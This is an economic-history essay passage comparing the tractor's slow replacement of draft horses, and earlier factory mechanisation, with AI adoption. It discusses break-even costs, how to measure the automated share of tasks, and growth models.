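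The second loss of workers was deliberate. At the end of 1964, the United States closed the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican labourers for seasonal farm work. The policy shut out almost half a million workers and was meant to improve pay and employment for those who remained. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether wages rose more in states that had relied more heavily on braceros. They detected no effect on wages or employment, and could reject the wage rise that economic theory predicts when technology stays the same.

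Clemens and colleagues report that farmers instead changed which crops they grew and adopted methods that needed less labour. A mechanical tomato harvester was ready when the programme ended, and nearly all of California's tomato growers were using it within about five years. A machine that is almost worth buying limits how far wages can rise, because growers will buy it rather than pay much more. In the Mississippi Delta, by contrast, a full set of machines for growing and picking cotton was still years away in 1927.

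### The break-even point for AI

AI also has a fixed cost and a running cost. Before a firm can use AI for a task, someone has to train a model or adapt an existing one. After that, each use needs only some computing power, a cost that engineers call inference. David's formula needs little change:

Break-even number of tasks = yearly fixed cost / (cost of one task by hand − cost of one task by AI)

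Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT applied this kind of test to computer vision in 2024, in *Beyond AI Exposure*. In one example, five bakers at a small bakery each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. They found that, across the American economy, only 23% of the wages paid for tasks computer vision could do went to tasks that were worth automating at the costs of the time.

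Estimates of what AI could do are therefore a poor guide to what firms will adopt. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2024) cites an estimate that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks, but stresses that the effect on workers depends on how quickly those tasks are automated. If it happens slowly, workers may have time to adjust.

Sharing lowers the fixed cost of AI, as it did for reapers. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* divides the cost of a vision system into training a general model and customizing it for a particular use. Developers can train the general model on a large public collection such as ImageNet, which has more than 20,000 image categories, and many firms can then build on the result. The bakery could start with a model that already recognizes objects, but would still have to train it to recognize spoiled flour.

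The customizing cost favours large firms, because a chain with 500 bakeries can spread it over 500 times as much flour. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, build this into a task model of computer vision, with costs based partly on their own experiments in adapting models. Differences in scale explain about 63% of the variation between tasks in how well AI competes with people. Using data for 2023 and recent estimates of how fast computing is getting cheaper, they project that 23% of firms will have automated with computer vision by 2035. These firms employ 60% of workers, so the average adopter would be about five times as large as the average firm that doesn't adopt. (This 23% is a share of firms and has nothing to do with Svanberg's, which is a share of wages.)

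In the same projection, labour's share of income falls at first and then recovers. Early on, AI takes over so many tasks as it gets cheaper that firms spend more on it relative to wages, even though each use costs less. Later, fewer tasks are close to switching to AI, so a further fall in price mostly lowers the cost of work AI already does. Lashkari and colleagues describe this as the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI dropping from above 1 to below 1. Their numbers are for computer vision, where a firm often needs its own trained model, and may not apply to language models.

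A firm can use a general language model without training anything and pay for each use, much as some farmers in 1852 hired a reaper for 50 to 75 cents an acre. The price has also fallen much faster than the price of steam power did. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Steam power became five times cheaper over the 110 years from 1800 to 1910.

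Lower running costs reduce the volume of work needed to justify automation much less than lower fixed costs do. Suppose an insurer pays $4 to have a person process a claim, and a language model can do it for 50 cents. Connecting the model to the insurer's records, testing it and checking its work costs $50,000 a year, so the insurer needs about 14,300 claims a year to break even. If the running cost falls by 90%, to 5 cents, the threshold drops only to about 12,700, because the model was already cheap compared with the person. If the fixed cost also falls to $10,000, the threshold drops to about 2,500. Much of that fixed cost is programming, so AI systems that write software could bring smaller firms over the threshold even if the price of running a model stopped falling.

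## Tractors and draft horses on American farms

An American corn farmer who bought a tractor in 1920 could use it to plough the fields but not to weed them, so the farmer still had to keep horses and feed them all year. This helps explain why tractors took about forty years to replace draft animals, even though a small, cheap tractor was on sale by 1917.

### Four decades of counts

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The number of horses peaked in 1915, but mules, which did much of the work in the South, kept increasing until 1925.

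| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors (millions) | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of draft power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.7 | 0.25 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 0.92 | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 1.57 | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 3.39 | 45.2% | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 | 4.69 | 69.8% | 97% (1960) |

The animal counts up to 1950 are US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimates from Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, and the last count is from USDA's census table *Horses and Mules*. The tractor counts are from USDA's *Specified Farm Equipment for the United States*, and those for 1950 and 1959 exclude garden tractors. Olmstead and Rhode estimated the shares of draft power.

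The decline was surprisingly even, with farms losing about 460,000 to 670,000 draft animals a year in every decade. Because the herd was shrinking, similar losses made up a growing share of it, about 3% a year in the 1920s and 10% a year in the 1950s. The number of horses in towns and mines fell much sooner, from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

A grown farm horse needed the crops from about three acres each year. In 1915, horses and mules on and off farms ate the output of 93 million acres of cropland. That fell to 65 million acres in 1930 and 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people. Another 80 million acres of pasture went mostly to cattle. Olmstead and Rhode think that this extra land almost surely lowered farm prices and contributed to the farm crisis between the wars.

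Tractors also saved labour, much of it in looking after draft animals. USDA estimated that tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care in 1944, compared with the years around 1919. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that farms in 1960 would have needed at least 1.7 million more workers to do the same work with horses, about a quarter of the number who still worked on farms that year.

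### The last job for the team

The first petrol tractors were enormous, and American farms had only about 1,000 of them in 1910. Ford's Fordson, launched in 1917, was small and cheap enough to sell widely, and by the early 1920s it made up three quarters of American tractor sales. It was good at ploughing and at pulling grain harvesters, but it was poorly suited to corn and cotton. Farmers had to drive a cultivator between the rows of these crops several times a season to kill weeds, and the Fordson sat too low to pass over growing plants and had wheels a fixed distance apart.

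Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 study that found tractors of this type could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops. A typical corn farm needed five or six horses without a tractor, and still needed four to six with one, for the jobs the tractor couldn't do.

Suppose a farm needs six horses without a tractor and five with one. The tractor does more than a third of the field operations but replaces only one horse, freeing the three acres that grew its feed. A tractor that could do every operation would replace all six horses and free 18 acres. The farm must keep enough horses for the most demanding job left to them, and a horse costs nearly as much to keep for 20 days of work as for 100. Most of the saving therefore came only when tractors took over the last task.

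This differs slightly from the bottleneck in the task model, where a slow manual task limits output. The corn farmer could produce as much as before, but had to pay for two sources of power. Southern planters had the same problem with the cotton pickers they kept all year.

In 1925, the farm equipment maker International Harvester put the Farmall on general sale. It was the first tractor that could do nearly all the field work. It had high clearance and adjustable wheels, so it could straddle crop rows, and a power take-off, a rotating shaft that carries the engine's power to the implement behind it. Ford had no similar project, and International Harvester nearly dropped its own. Its executives voted to stop the funding in 1921, and only a special fund from the company's president kept the project going.

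Competitors soon copied the Farmall, and general-purpose models rose from 38% of tractor sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, let tractors haul loads and travel between distant fields, two more jobs that had kept horses on the farm. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had rubber tyres. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

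| Power on the farm | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals only | 53.0% | 38.8% | 30.5% | 17.4% |
| Animals and tractor | 18.6% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Tractor only | 4.5% | 9.5% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 26.8% | 22.6% | 24.7% |

In 1940, about four fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept draft animals. By 1954, only about a third did. Many of the farms with neither a tractor nor draft animals probably hired a contractor with a tractor.

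Some farmers kept horses they rarely used. In a 1956 survey that Csorba reports, nearly three quarters of the tractor owners who still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. Horses still planted about 12% of the corn and cotton acreage covered by planting machines and did 9% of the ordinary ploughing, mainly on small farms without a tractor. Affection also kept the number of horses up, because some farmers let old horses live out their days. Only 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

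### Wages, breeders and cornfields

After inflation, an average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s, yet farmers bought far fewer in the 1920s. Many economic historians concluded that something held farmers back, such as a lack of credit. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers faced no such barrier. In their model, farmers can rent any amount of land, labour, horses and tractors each year, have no trouble borrowing and have all the information they need. The model calculates how many tractors a profit-seeking farmer would use at each year's prices.

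The calculation depends on the quality of the tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri compared the prices and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955 and found that average quality more than doubled, while the real price rose only modestly. In their account, wages matter even more in the later years. Real farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Higher wages made horses less attractive because every team needed a driver and daily care, and because the estimated elasticity of substitution between horses and labour is only 1.1, compared with 1.7 between tractors and labour. The elasticity between tractor power and horse power is about 5.5, so a modest change in relative cost was enough to move a lot of work from one to the other.

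The model follows the actual number of tractors closely. It predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and far too few if quality is held at its 1910 level instead. But Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test the model. It also predicts a much steeper fall in horses after 1940 than occurred.

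Olmstead and Rhode use state-level data from 1920 to 1959 and let farm size and tractor ownership affect each other. They find that 10% more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8%, and that tractors in turn led farmers to take on more land. But farms grew slowly, so larger farms account for only about 8% of the rise in tractor ownership, measured in log odds. Cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages account for another 22%. Most of the rest comes from changes over time that they can't separate with their data, including better designs and farmers' growing knowledge of tractors.

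The spread of tractors also changed the market for horses, which most earlier studies took for granted. The real price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and feed became cheaper because fewer animals were eating it. Tractors thus made their main competitor cheaper, even in regions where few farms had them. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had already halved in five years. Some of the horses came from California, where Caterpillar dealers took them in part exchange for tractors and shipped them south to keep them off the local market.

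Breeders reacted much faster than the total number of horses suggests. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a colt, a ratio similar to Tobin's q, which divides an asset's market price by its replacement cost. A lasting 10% fall in the ratio cut the number of colts per horse by roughly 7 to 9%. By 1931, breeders were producing about half the colts needed to maintain the herd. The average draft animal was about 9 years old in 1923 and more than 12.5 in 1935. Tractors dominated new purchases some thirty years before the old stock of horses was gone. In most years from the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30% of the new power capacity that farms acquired.

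Manuelli and Seshadri find that falling horse prices made hardly any difference to the number of tractors, which seems to contradict Olmstead and Rhode's argument. They attribute this to the price of a horse being a small part of the cost of using it. However, their experiment holds only the price of horses fixed. It does not test the effect of cheaper feed, which is half of Olmstead and Rhode's argument, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks.

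Gross objects to treating tractor quality as a single number for the whole country. A Fordson worked very well in a Kansas wheat field but, whatever its price, was nearly useless for much of the work in an Iowa cornfield. If this limitation slowed adoption, tractors should have spread first in wheat-growing areas and later in corn-growing ones. Gross tests this with data on more than 1,000 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat, while the share of farmland in corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940, after the general-purpose tractor arrived, the pattern reversed.

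The ages of the tractors also fit this explanation. In 1940, farms in wheat counties were much more likely to have a tractor built before 1930, while farms in corn counties were much more likely to have one built after 1935. The result holds when Gross controls for farm size, debt, New Deal spending, the Dust Bowl and the spread of hybrid corn. Mechanical corn harvesters can't explain the change either, since at most about 10% of Iowa farms had one in 1940, while 55% had a tractor. Gross estimates that if early tractors had spread as quickly in corn counties as in wheat counties, tractor ownership in the Midwest would have been about 26% higher in 1930.

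The 1930s are the best decade for comparing these explanations, because labour was cheap. In the region from Ohio to Wisconsin, which includes much of the Corn Belt, the share of farms with a tractor still rose from 25% in 1930 to 40% in 1940. This favours Gross's account, since tractors should have spread little if wages had been decisive. In the 1940s, the design of the tractor had largely settled and wages doubled, which favours Manuelli and Seshadri's account. Gross also suggests that wartime labour shortages helped Midwestern counties with little wheat or corn to catch up. A wider range of uses seems to have determined when tractors could spread in a region, while wages and prices had more influence on how fast they then spread.

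### Are workers like horses?

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its place in production the way farm horses had, when tractors first reduced their role and then ended it. Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made the same comparison in his 2025 essay "Horses". He writes that engines improved steadily for two centuries and that horses were unaffected for most of that time. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of American horses disappeared. On this view, AI could also replace people suddenly even if it improves steadily.

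The counts don't support those dates. The number of horses and mules on farms fell by 59% between 1930 and 1950, and few were left elsewhere by 1950. The farm count took from 1918 to 1959 to fall by almost 90%.

Horses were replaced faster where a machine could do all their work. Town horses mostly hauled loads, which trucks could also do, and the number of horses not on farms fell by about 80% between 1920 and 1925. From Ohio to Wisconsin, the share of farms with animals but no tractor fell from 40% in 1940 to 5% in 1954. Andy Jones's claim therefore fits particular places and jobs better than the country as a whole, where the decline was gradual because machines became able to do all of the horses' work at different times on different farms.

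"Steady improvement" is also a doubtful description of the tractor. Its quality-adjusted price fell steeply until the mid-1920s and then changed little, although most of the horses were still at work. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, recounts that James Watt devised horsepower to help sell steam engines, after watching a horse turn a mill. Horsepower is a good measure for a mill, but it doesn't show whether a tractor fits between rows of corn. A single measure of AI capability could mislead in the same way if an essential part of a job depends on something it doesn't measure.

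Critics of the parallel between horses and people point out that horses owned nothing, so all the savings from tractors went to others. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee noted in a 2015 essay in *Foreign Affairs* that people can own capital and can vote for policies that share its income. These differences protect a worker without savings only if governments adopt such policies.

Horses also differed from human workers in that breeders controlled their numbers, and raised fewer when the price fell. The human population doesn't follow wages like this, so the falling number of horses is a poor guide to human employment. The price of a horse is a closer equivalent to a wage, and it more than halved while most horses still had work. This comparison is still imperfect because a horse needs a driver, so rising human wages made it more expensive to use, whereas a person who accepts lower pay is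 cheaper to employ.

The most important objection is that horses couldn't take up new tasks. The tractor also displaced people, but they could move to factories, shops and offices. According to Manuelli and Seshadri, farm employment fell from 11.67 million full-time workers in 1910 to 5.97 million in 1960, yet real farm wages doubled in the 1940s. Farmers had to pay more to keep the workers who remained. If a machine could also do the factory and office work, displaced workers would not have those jobs to move to, so the history of the tractor is little reassurance about AI that can do nearly everything.

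Short of that point, AI is likely to affect different workers, industries and places differently. DeLong discusses whether people are more like horses or like coal, whose use grew as steam engines improved. Because the effects vary, people can be like either. The most common job in the San Francisco Bay Area, home to many of the leading AI companies, is home health aide.

People eventually found more use for horses. A USDA survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in the United States at the start of 1999, and farms had more of them than in 1960. Owners kept almost all of them for recreation.

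## Measuring how much work has been automated since the eighteenth century

Tasks are harder to count than horses or tractors, and no statistical agency publishes a series for the automated share, f. Agencies collect figures on jobs, hours, wages and investment because firms keep records of them. Few firms record how long each step of production took, or whether a person or a machine did it. Surveys of occupations list tasks, but only those in jobs people still hold, so they omit work that machines have taken over completely.

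The United States government once tried to measure production task by task. In 1894 Congress, concerned that the men who remembered the old hand methods were dying, told Commissioner of Labor Carroll Wright to compare hand and machine production. The Hand and Machine Labor study took five years and filled almost 1,600 pages, but Wright's staff had no way to add up the results. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, digitized the two volumes and added them up.

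### American factories in the 1890s

For each of 626 manufactured products, Wright's agents found a workshop that made it by hand and a factory that made it with machines. They recorded every operation, the time it took and its source of power, and matched the hand operations to their factory equivalents. Making men's laced shoes took 72 operations by hand and 173 in a factory, 80 of which used steam power.

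The share of work that used steam or water power depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Share using steam or water power |
|---|---|
| Factory operations that hand workers also did | 55% |
| All factory operations, including new ones | 48% |
| Working time in the factories | 52% |
| Value of all American manufacturing output, 1904 | 94% |

The last figure is so high partly because it counts a plant's entire output if the plant used any power, even if half of its operations still relied on hand tools.

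In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) found that the matched operations took on average 17% as long in the factory as by hand. Power explains between a quarter and a third of this gain. Their main estimate implies that factory operations took about 11% of the hand time with power and about 30% without it. Factories also saved time by making goods in large batches and by dividing the work more finely, so that a typical worker did a single operation. Labour saved is therefore a poor measure of f, since much of the saving did not come from machines replacing people.

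The study also found that a third of factory operations had no equivalent in hand production, although these took only 16% of working time. These new operations included looking after the steam engines, supervising, inspecting and packing. Only 4% of hand operations disappeared altogether.

These percentages probably overestimate f. Wright's agents looked for the most modern factories, and the products were not a representative sample. Atack and colleagues also count an operation as mechanized if any part of it used power, even if a worker still did the rest. In shoe factories, for example, a machine trimmed the surplus leather, but a skilled worker had to hold the shoe against the blade and could easily ruin it.

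### A century of weaving

Bessen (2008) reports in *More Machines or Better Machines?* that an American weaver in 1902 made more than 25 times as much cotton cloth per hour as one in 1802. A yard of cloth therefore took about 96% less weaving time, but this reduction alone does not show that 96% of weaving had been automated.

The first power looms took over most of a handloom weaver's manual work. They raised and lowered the lengthwise threads, sent the shuttle across, beat each new thread into place and wound up the finished cloth. But when a bobbin ran out, the loom stopped until the weaver replaced it. Machines that replaced bobbins automatically appeared only at the end of the nineteenth century. Weavers also had to mend broken threads and free jammed shuttles.

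How long a loom stood idle depended heavily on the weaver's skill. A loom able to make four yards an hour would produce three with a weaver who kept it running 75% of the time, but less than one with a beginner who managed 20%. Bessen concludes that much of the saving in labour relative to capital came from what weavers learned on the job. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), a later version of the study, finds that little of the growth in output per hour came from firms responding to relatively more expensive labour by using more machines.

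Employment figures can be even more misleading. According to Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so making it would have taken roughly three times as many hours of work. Anyone who measured automation by the number of textile workers would have wrongly concluded that it was declining.

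### Horsepower and headcounts in Britain

No study like Wright's exists for eighteenth-century Britain, so historians have to rely on rough proxies such as installed power. By Crafts's figures, given earlier, combined steam and water power rose from 75,000 horsepower in 1760 to about 9.8 million in 1907, a 130-fold increase.

Horsepower measures how much work machines did but is a poor measure of how many different tasks they did. A mill that doubles its spindles needs more power but hasn't automated any new tasks. British steam and water power more than quadrupled between 1870 and 1907. The share of tasks automated, f, could not have quadrupled if it was already above 25%, because it cannot exceed 100%. Total horsepower also doesn't show the large differences between industries, and it leaves out working animals, which the task model counts as capital.

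The number of workers in each trade gives a better idea of when the trade changed. Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) shows that Britain had more handloom weavers than cotton factory workers until 1833. Factory employment began growing quickly in the early 1820s, but the number of handloom weavers didn't fall until the 1830s. The factory total includes spinners, so these figures don't show what share of cloth came from power looms. Neither proxy gives a value of f for Britain as a whole.

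### Asking a language model about the years since 1950

Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but decided that the job would be enormous and the results hard to keep consistent. They instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool in which a language model searches for sources and writes up what it finds.

The model first lists 100 to 150 tasks that are essential to a sector. People must be able to do each task in principle, and the sector must have done it in 1950 and still do it today. For the car industry, the examples in the instructions are fitting windscreens and managing the factory. The model then estimates what percentage of each task was automated at ten-year intervals, taking into account how many producers had adopted the relevant machine. The average over all the tasks is f.

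| Year | Automated share, f | Automation rate, x, since the previous date | Capital share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | – | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 1.6% a year | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 1.9% a year | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 1.7% a year | 42% |

These figures are for American private business. The share of tasks that people did fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, which gives the average automation rate:

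x = ln(0.67 / 0.19) / 73 = 1.7% a year

The rise in f slowed from 0.9 percentage points a year before 1975 to 0.4 points after 2000, but x hardly changed from about 1.7% a year, a rate that halves the manual share about every 40 years. In agriculture, x averaged 2.0% from 1950 to 2021. Between 1987 and 2017, it was 4.2% in computers and electronics, 3.2% in software, 2.4% in motor vehicles and 1.6% in retail.

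The rate for private business cannot have held for long before 1950. Projected backwards, it makes f zero in 1927, when American factories had been using steam for generations. Even if f had been zero in 1760, an average x of only 0.2% a year would have raised it to 33% by 1950. Either automation became much faster in the twentieth century or the series starts too low.

It would be a mistake to combine Jones and Tonetti's figure of 33% for 1950 with the figure for the 1890s, when about half of factory operations used power, in one long series. Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated only if no human is involved, so the work done at the trimming machine would not count. Their figure also covers shops and offices, not only factories.

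Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and they have not yet repeated it enough times to calculate margins of error. A summary of their February 2026 talk puts the share of tasks automated each year at 2%, while the March draft puts it at 1.7%. The model's answers also depend on written records, which tend to cover the arrival of a new machine more fully than the workers who carried on without it.

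The list of tasks is another source of error. The model calls for equal weights, but the result still depends on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose machines do five of the ten tasks on a list, including harvesting grain. If the list instead splits harvesting into cutting, threshing and cleaning, machines do seven of twelve tasks, and f rises from 50% to 58% although machines do no more work than before.

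### Estimates from incomes, job ratings and patents

Income data offer a way to avoid lists of tasks. Benjamin Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, derive a simple relation between the capital share and f:

capital share = f / M

M is the productivity of machines. A higher M makes automated tasks cheaper, which lowers capital's share of income. If that share is 35%, f is 35% when M is 1 and 70% when M is 2.

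M is hard to estimate. According to Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones and Liu infer both f and M from industry data by assuming that automation and better machines are the only sources of productivity growth. They find little growth in machine productivity in manufacturing since 1960, so their f should roughly follow the capital share. In the language model's series, f rose about 2.5-fold in private business while the capital share rose from 35% to 42%, so M would have had to double. The two estimates don't directly contradict each other, because one covers manufacturing and the other all private business, but it is hard to see them as independent confirmation of the same trend. Another problem with inferring f from incomes is that anything else that raises the capital share, such as less competition between firms, looks like automation.

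Ratings of jobs provide a third measure. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) analysed 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Hanson writes in *No Recent Automation Revolution* that he and Scholl found no net change in the overall level of automation and no change in which kinds of job were more likely to be automated. In the language model's series, by contrast, machines took over about a third of the remaining manual tasks between 2000 and 2023.

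Both findings could be right. When software takes over part of a job, people fill the time with tasks that software can't do, so the job may seem no more automated than before. Hanson also accepts that changes in how people use words may hide a rise in automation. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might seem ordinary twenty years later.

The ratings are also sparse, with fewer than two reports per type of job over twenty years. O*NET, the federal database that describes American occupations, has a similar problem. According to *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020), each annual release has new information from workers in about 100 occupations and repeats older ratings for the other 800. The job ratings are good evidence against a sudden wave of automation before 2019, but they could easily miss steady automation of 1.7% a year.

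Patents go back further. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, use language models to estimate how exposed each occupation was to new technology over almost two centuries. NBER's summary of the paper, *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, reports that patents related to interpersonal tasks grew from almost none to only about 5% of the total by 2010, which suggests that inventors had left most of that work to people. *New Frontiers* (2023), by David Autor and colleagues, finds that demand for an occupation's workers falls when inventions automate their tasks and rises when inventions help them do their work. The same occupations tend to get both kinds of invention, so a high exposure score doesn't show whether machines took over the work.

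### Tasks that did not exist before

Any measure of f needs a rule for work that did not exist in 1800, such as repairing computers or entering data into spreadsheets. Jones and Tonetti treat such work, like the tractor, as a new way of doing an old task. Filling in a spreadsheet, for example, might count as a modern way of keeping accounts. Their technical reason is that every task in their model is essential, so adding one can reduce output, which would be an odd result of inventing something useful. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

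For measurement, however, the rule probably makes f too high, because the list leaves out work that began after 1950. In 1890s factories, about 37% of new operations used power, compared with 55% of operations that hand workers had also done.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a third of today's tasks are new since 1950, the same proportion as in those factories, and that machines do 37% of the new tasks and 81% of the older ones. Then f for all tasks is about 66%. The manual share has fallen from 67% to 34%, so x is just under 1% a year instead of 1.7%. The proportions come from another century, but they make the lower rate plausible. Jones and Tonetti test an x of half their estimate and find that it greatly changes how much growth they can attribute to automation.

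### The choice of weights

Even with a perfect record of who did every task, researchers would still have to decide how much each task should count. For example, the people of a hypothetical village might work 100 hours a day in total, both in 1800 and today.

| Work | Hours in 1800 | Hours today | Who does it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing food | 60 | 0 | Machines |
| Making cloth | 25 | 0 | Machines |
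| Nursing and teaching | 15 | 60 | People |
| Repairing and programming machines | 0 | 40 | People |

If tasks are weighted by the hours people worked on them in 1800, 85% of the village's work has been automated. Weighting by the hours people work today gives zero, because people now work only on the tasks that haven't been automated. A plain count gives 50%, since machines do two of the four tasks. If the village spends 40% of its income on machines and the rest on wages, weighting by current cost gives 40%.

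In the task model, the automated share of tasks, weighted by current cost, equals the capital share, because all spending on automated tasks goes to the owners of machines. In American private business, f measured by count rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Measured by cost, it fell from 35% in 1950 to 33% in 1975, was still 33% in 2000, and rose to 42% by 2023.

The two measures diverged because automated tasks became cheap. Cotton mills in the United States produced over 800 times as much per hour of labour in 2011 as in 1810, according to Bessen. The output of an hour's labour in 2011 therefore counts as over 800 hours of work at 1810 productivity, but only one hour at 2011 productivity. The same change has happened faster with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of private-business income fell from a peak of about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3% now, although firms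 have vastly more computing power.

Weights from 1800 show how much of the work people did then is now done by machines. Weights based on current costs show how much a small improvement in all machines would add to output today. Weights based on current wages are the natural choice for estimating how much of people's present work AI might take over, but they can't show how much machines have already done.

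### What "AI can do 20% of tasks" means

A claim that AI can do 20% of tasks usually refers to work that people do now. In the village, AI that took over half of the repairing and programming would do 20 of the 100 hours, or 20% of today's work. Using the weights of 1800, it would add nothing to f, since nobody did that work then.

In the language model's series, automating 20% of the remaining manual tasks would raise f from 81% to about 85%. Ordinary automation, at 1.7% a year, does that in 13 years. The amount is smaller if the claim covers only cognitive tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume in one of their examples that cognitive work earns half of all pay. A fifth of cognitive work would then be a tenth of all paid work, or about six years of ordinary automation if pay is a fair guide to the number of tasks. If AI automated that 20% in a single year, it would be a sharp break with the past,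 but the same change over a decade would be close to normal.

The base year also affects how such figures change over time. Davidson fixes his weights at 2020 wages, so his percentage can eventually reach 100, whereas the percentage from a yearly survey of current jobs might never do so. Suppose AI takes over 20% of people's current work every decade, and people fill the time with other work. A survey of how much work AI had taken over in the past ten years would find 20% each time, even though after three decades AI would be doing 49% of the original work.

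The tasks that machines can do also differ from the tasks they actually do, and this was true of steam as well. Atack and colleagues had an expert in the history of technology sort the verbs that described hand operations in Wright's study, without looking at the study itself. The expert put cutting and sewing in the group that machines somewhere in the world could do, at least in some cases, by 1900, and put overseeing and finishing in the other group. About 81% of the operations had a verb from the first group, but only about 53% used power in the factories, which were among the most modern in the country.

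## When a rising automated share speeds up growth

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. Income per person grew at about 2% a year throughout, though the earliest task model implies that the growth rate should have more than tripled. Economists trying to fix that model arrived at a more useful rule, which links growth to the automation rate, x.

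### Zeira's prediction

Joseph Zeira's 1998 model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at exactly 1. Aghion and colleagues write its simplest version as:

Y = A × K^f × L^(1−f)

Y is output, A is productivity, and K and L are total capital and labour. At this elasticity, buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each task however cheap it becomes, so the capital share equals f. In the long run, output per worker grows at:

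growth = g / (1 − f)

Here g is the growth rate of A. The division by 1 − f comes from investment. Suppose g is 1% and f is 0.5. Higher productivity raises output by 1%, and part of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output by another 0.5%. Part of that output also becomes machines, which add 0.25%, and so on, until total growth reaches 2%. When f is 0.8, each round is 80% as large as the one before, and growth reaches 5%.

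If f had risen from 33% to 81%, as in the American series, growth of 2% a year in 1950 would have become 7% by 2023. The capital share would also have reached 81%, but it was 42%. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed steady growth and a steady capital share among the basic facts of growth, and both fit the United States well for most of the twentieth century.

### New tasks, cheap tasks and better machines

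One way to keep growth steady is to keep f steady by inventing new tasks for people as fast as machines take over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) find in *The Race Between Man and Machine* that automation lowers labour's share of income and may even lower wages, while new tasks do the opposite. The adoption rule suggests why new tasks might keep pace with automation. When wages fall relative to the rent of machines, automating another task saves less money, so inventing new tasks for people becomes more attractive.

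This explanation requires many new tasks. Suppose people do two thirds of all tasks and machines take over 1.7% of those each year. To keep f at one third, new tasks would have to replace about 1.1% of the whole list every year, which adds up to more than four fifths of the list from 1950 to 2023. New tasks can appear on a large scale, since a third of operations in the factories of the 1890s had no equivalent in hand production. But they probably explain only part of the stability of f.

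Aghion and colleagues instead let f rise and set σ below 1. Automated tasks then get cheaper faster than people buy more of them, so their share of spending tends to shrink. If σ is 0.5 and one machine does as much as one worker, income divides as follows:

capital share / labour share = (f / (1 − f))² / (capital per worker)

Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the top of this fraction by 2.25. If capital per worker also rises 2.25-fold, the division of income stays the same.

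In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining manual tasks each year. The capital share rises from zero to about a third and stays there even as the automated share of tasks, f, approaches 100%. Growth settles at a constant rate. Industries that automated early, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, and newly automated ones take their place.

That simulation unrealistically leaves out improvements in the machines themselves. Jones and Liu include them and describe a "tug of war" between wider automation, which raises the capital share, and better machines, which lower it. The two can balance, and growth can be steady, long before machines do everything. Better machines both lower the cost of automated tasks and bring the next task closer to the point where a machine is worth using, so an exact balance need not be a coincidence.

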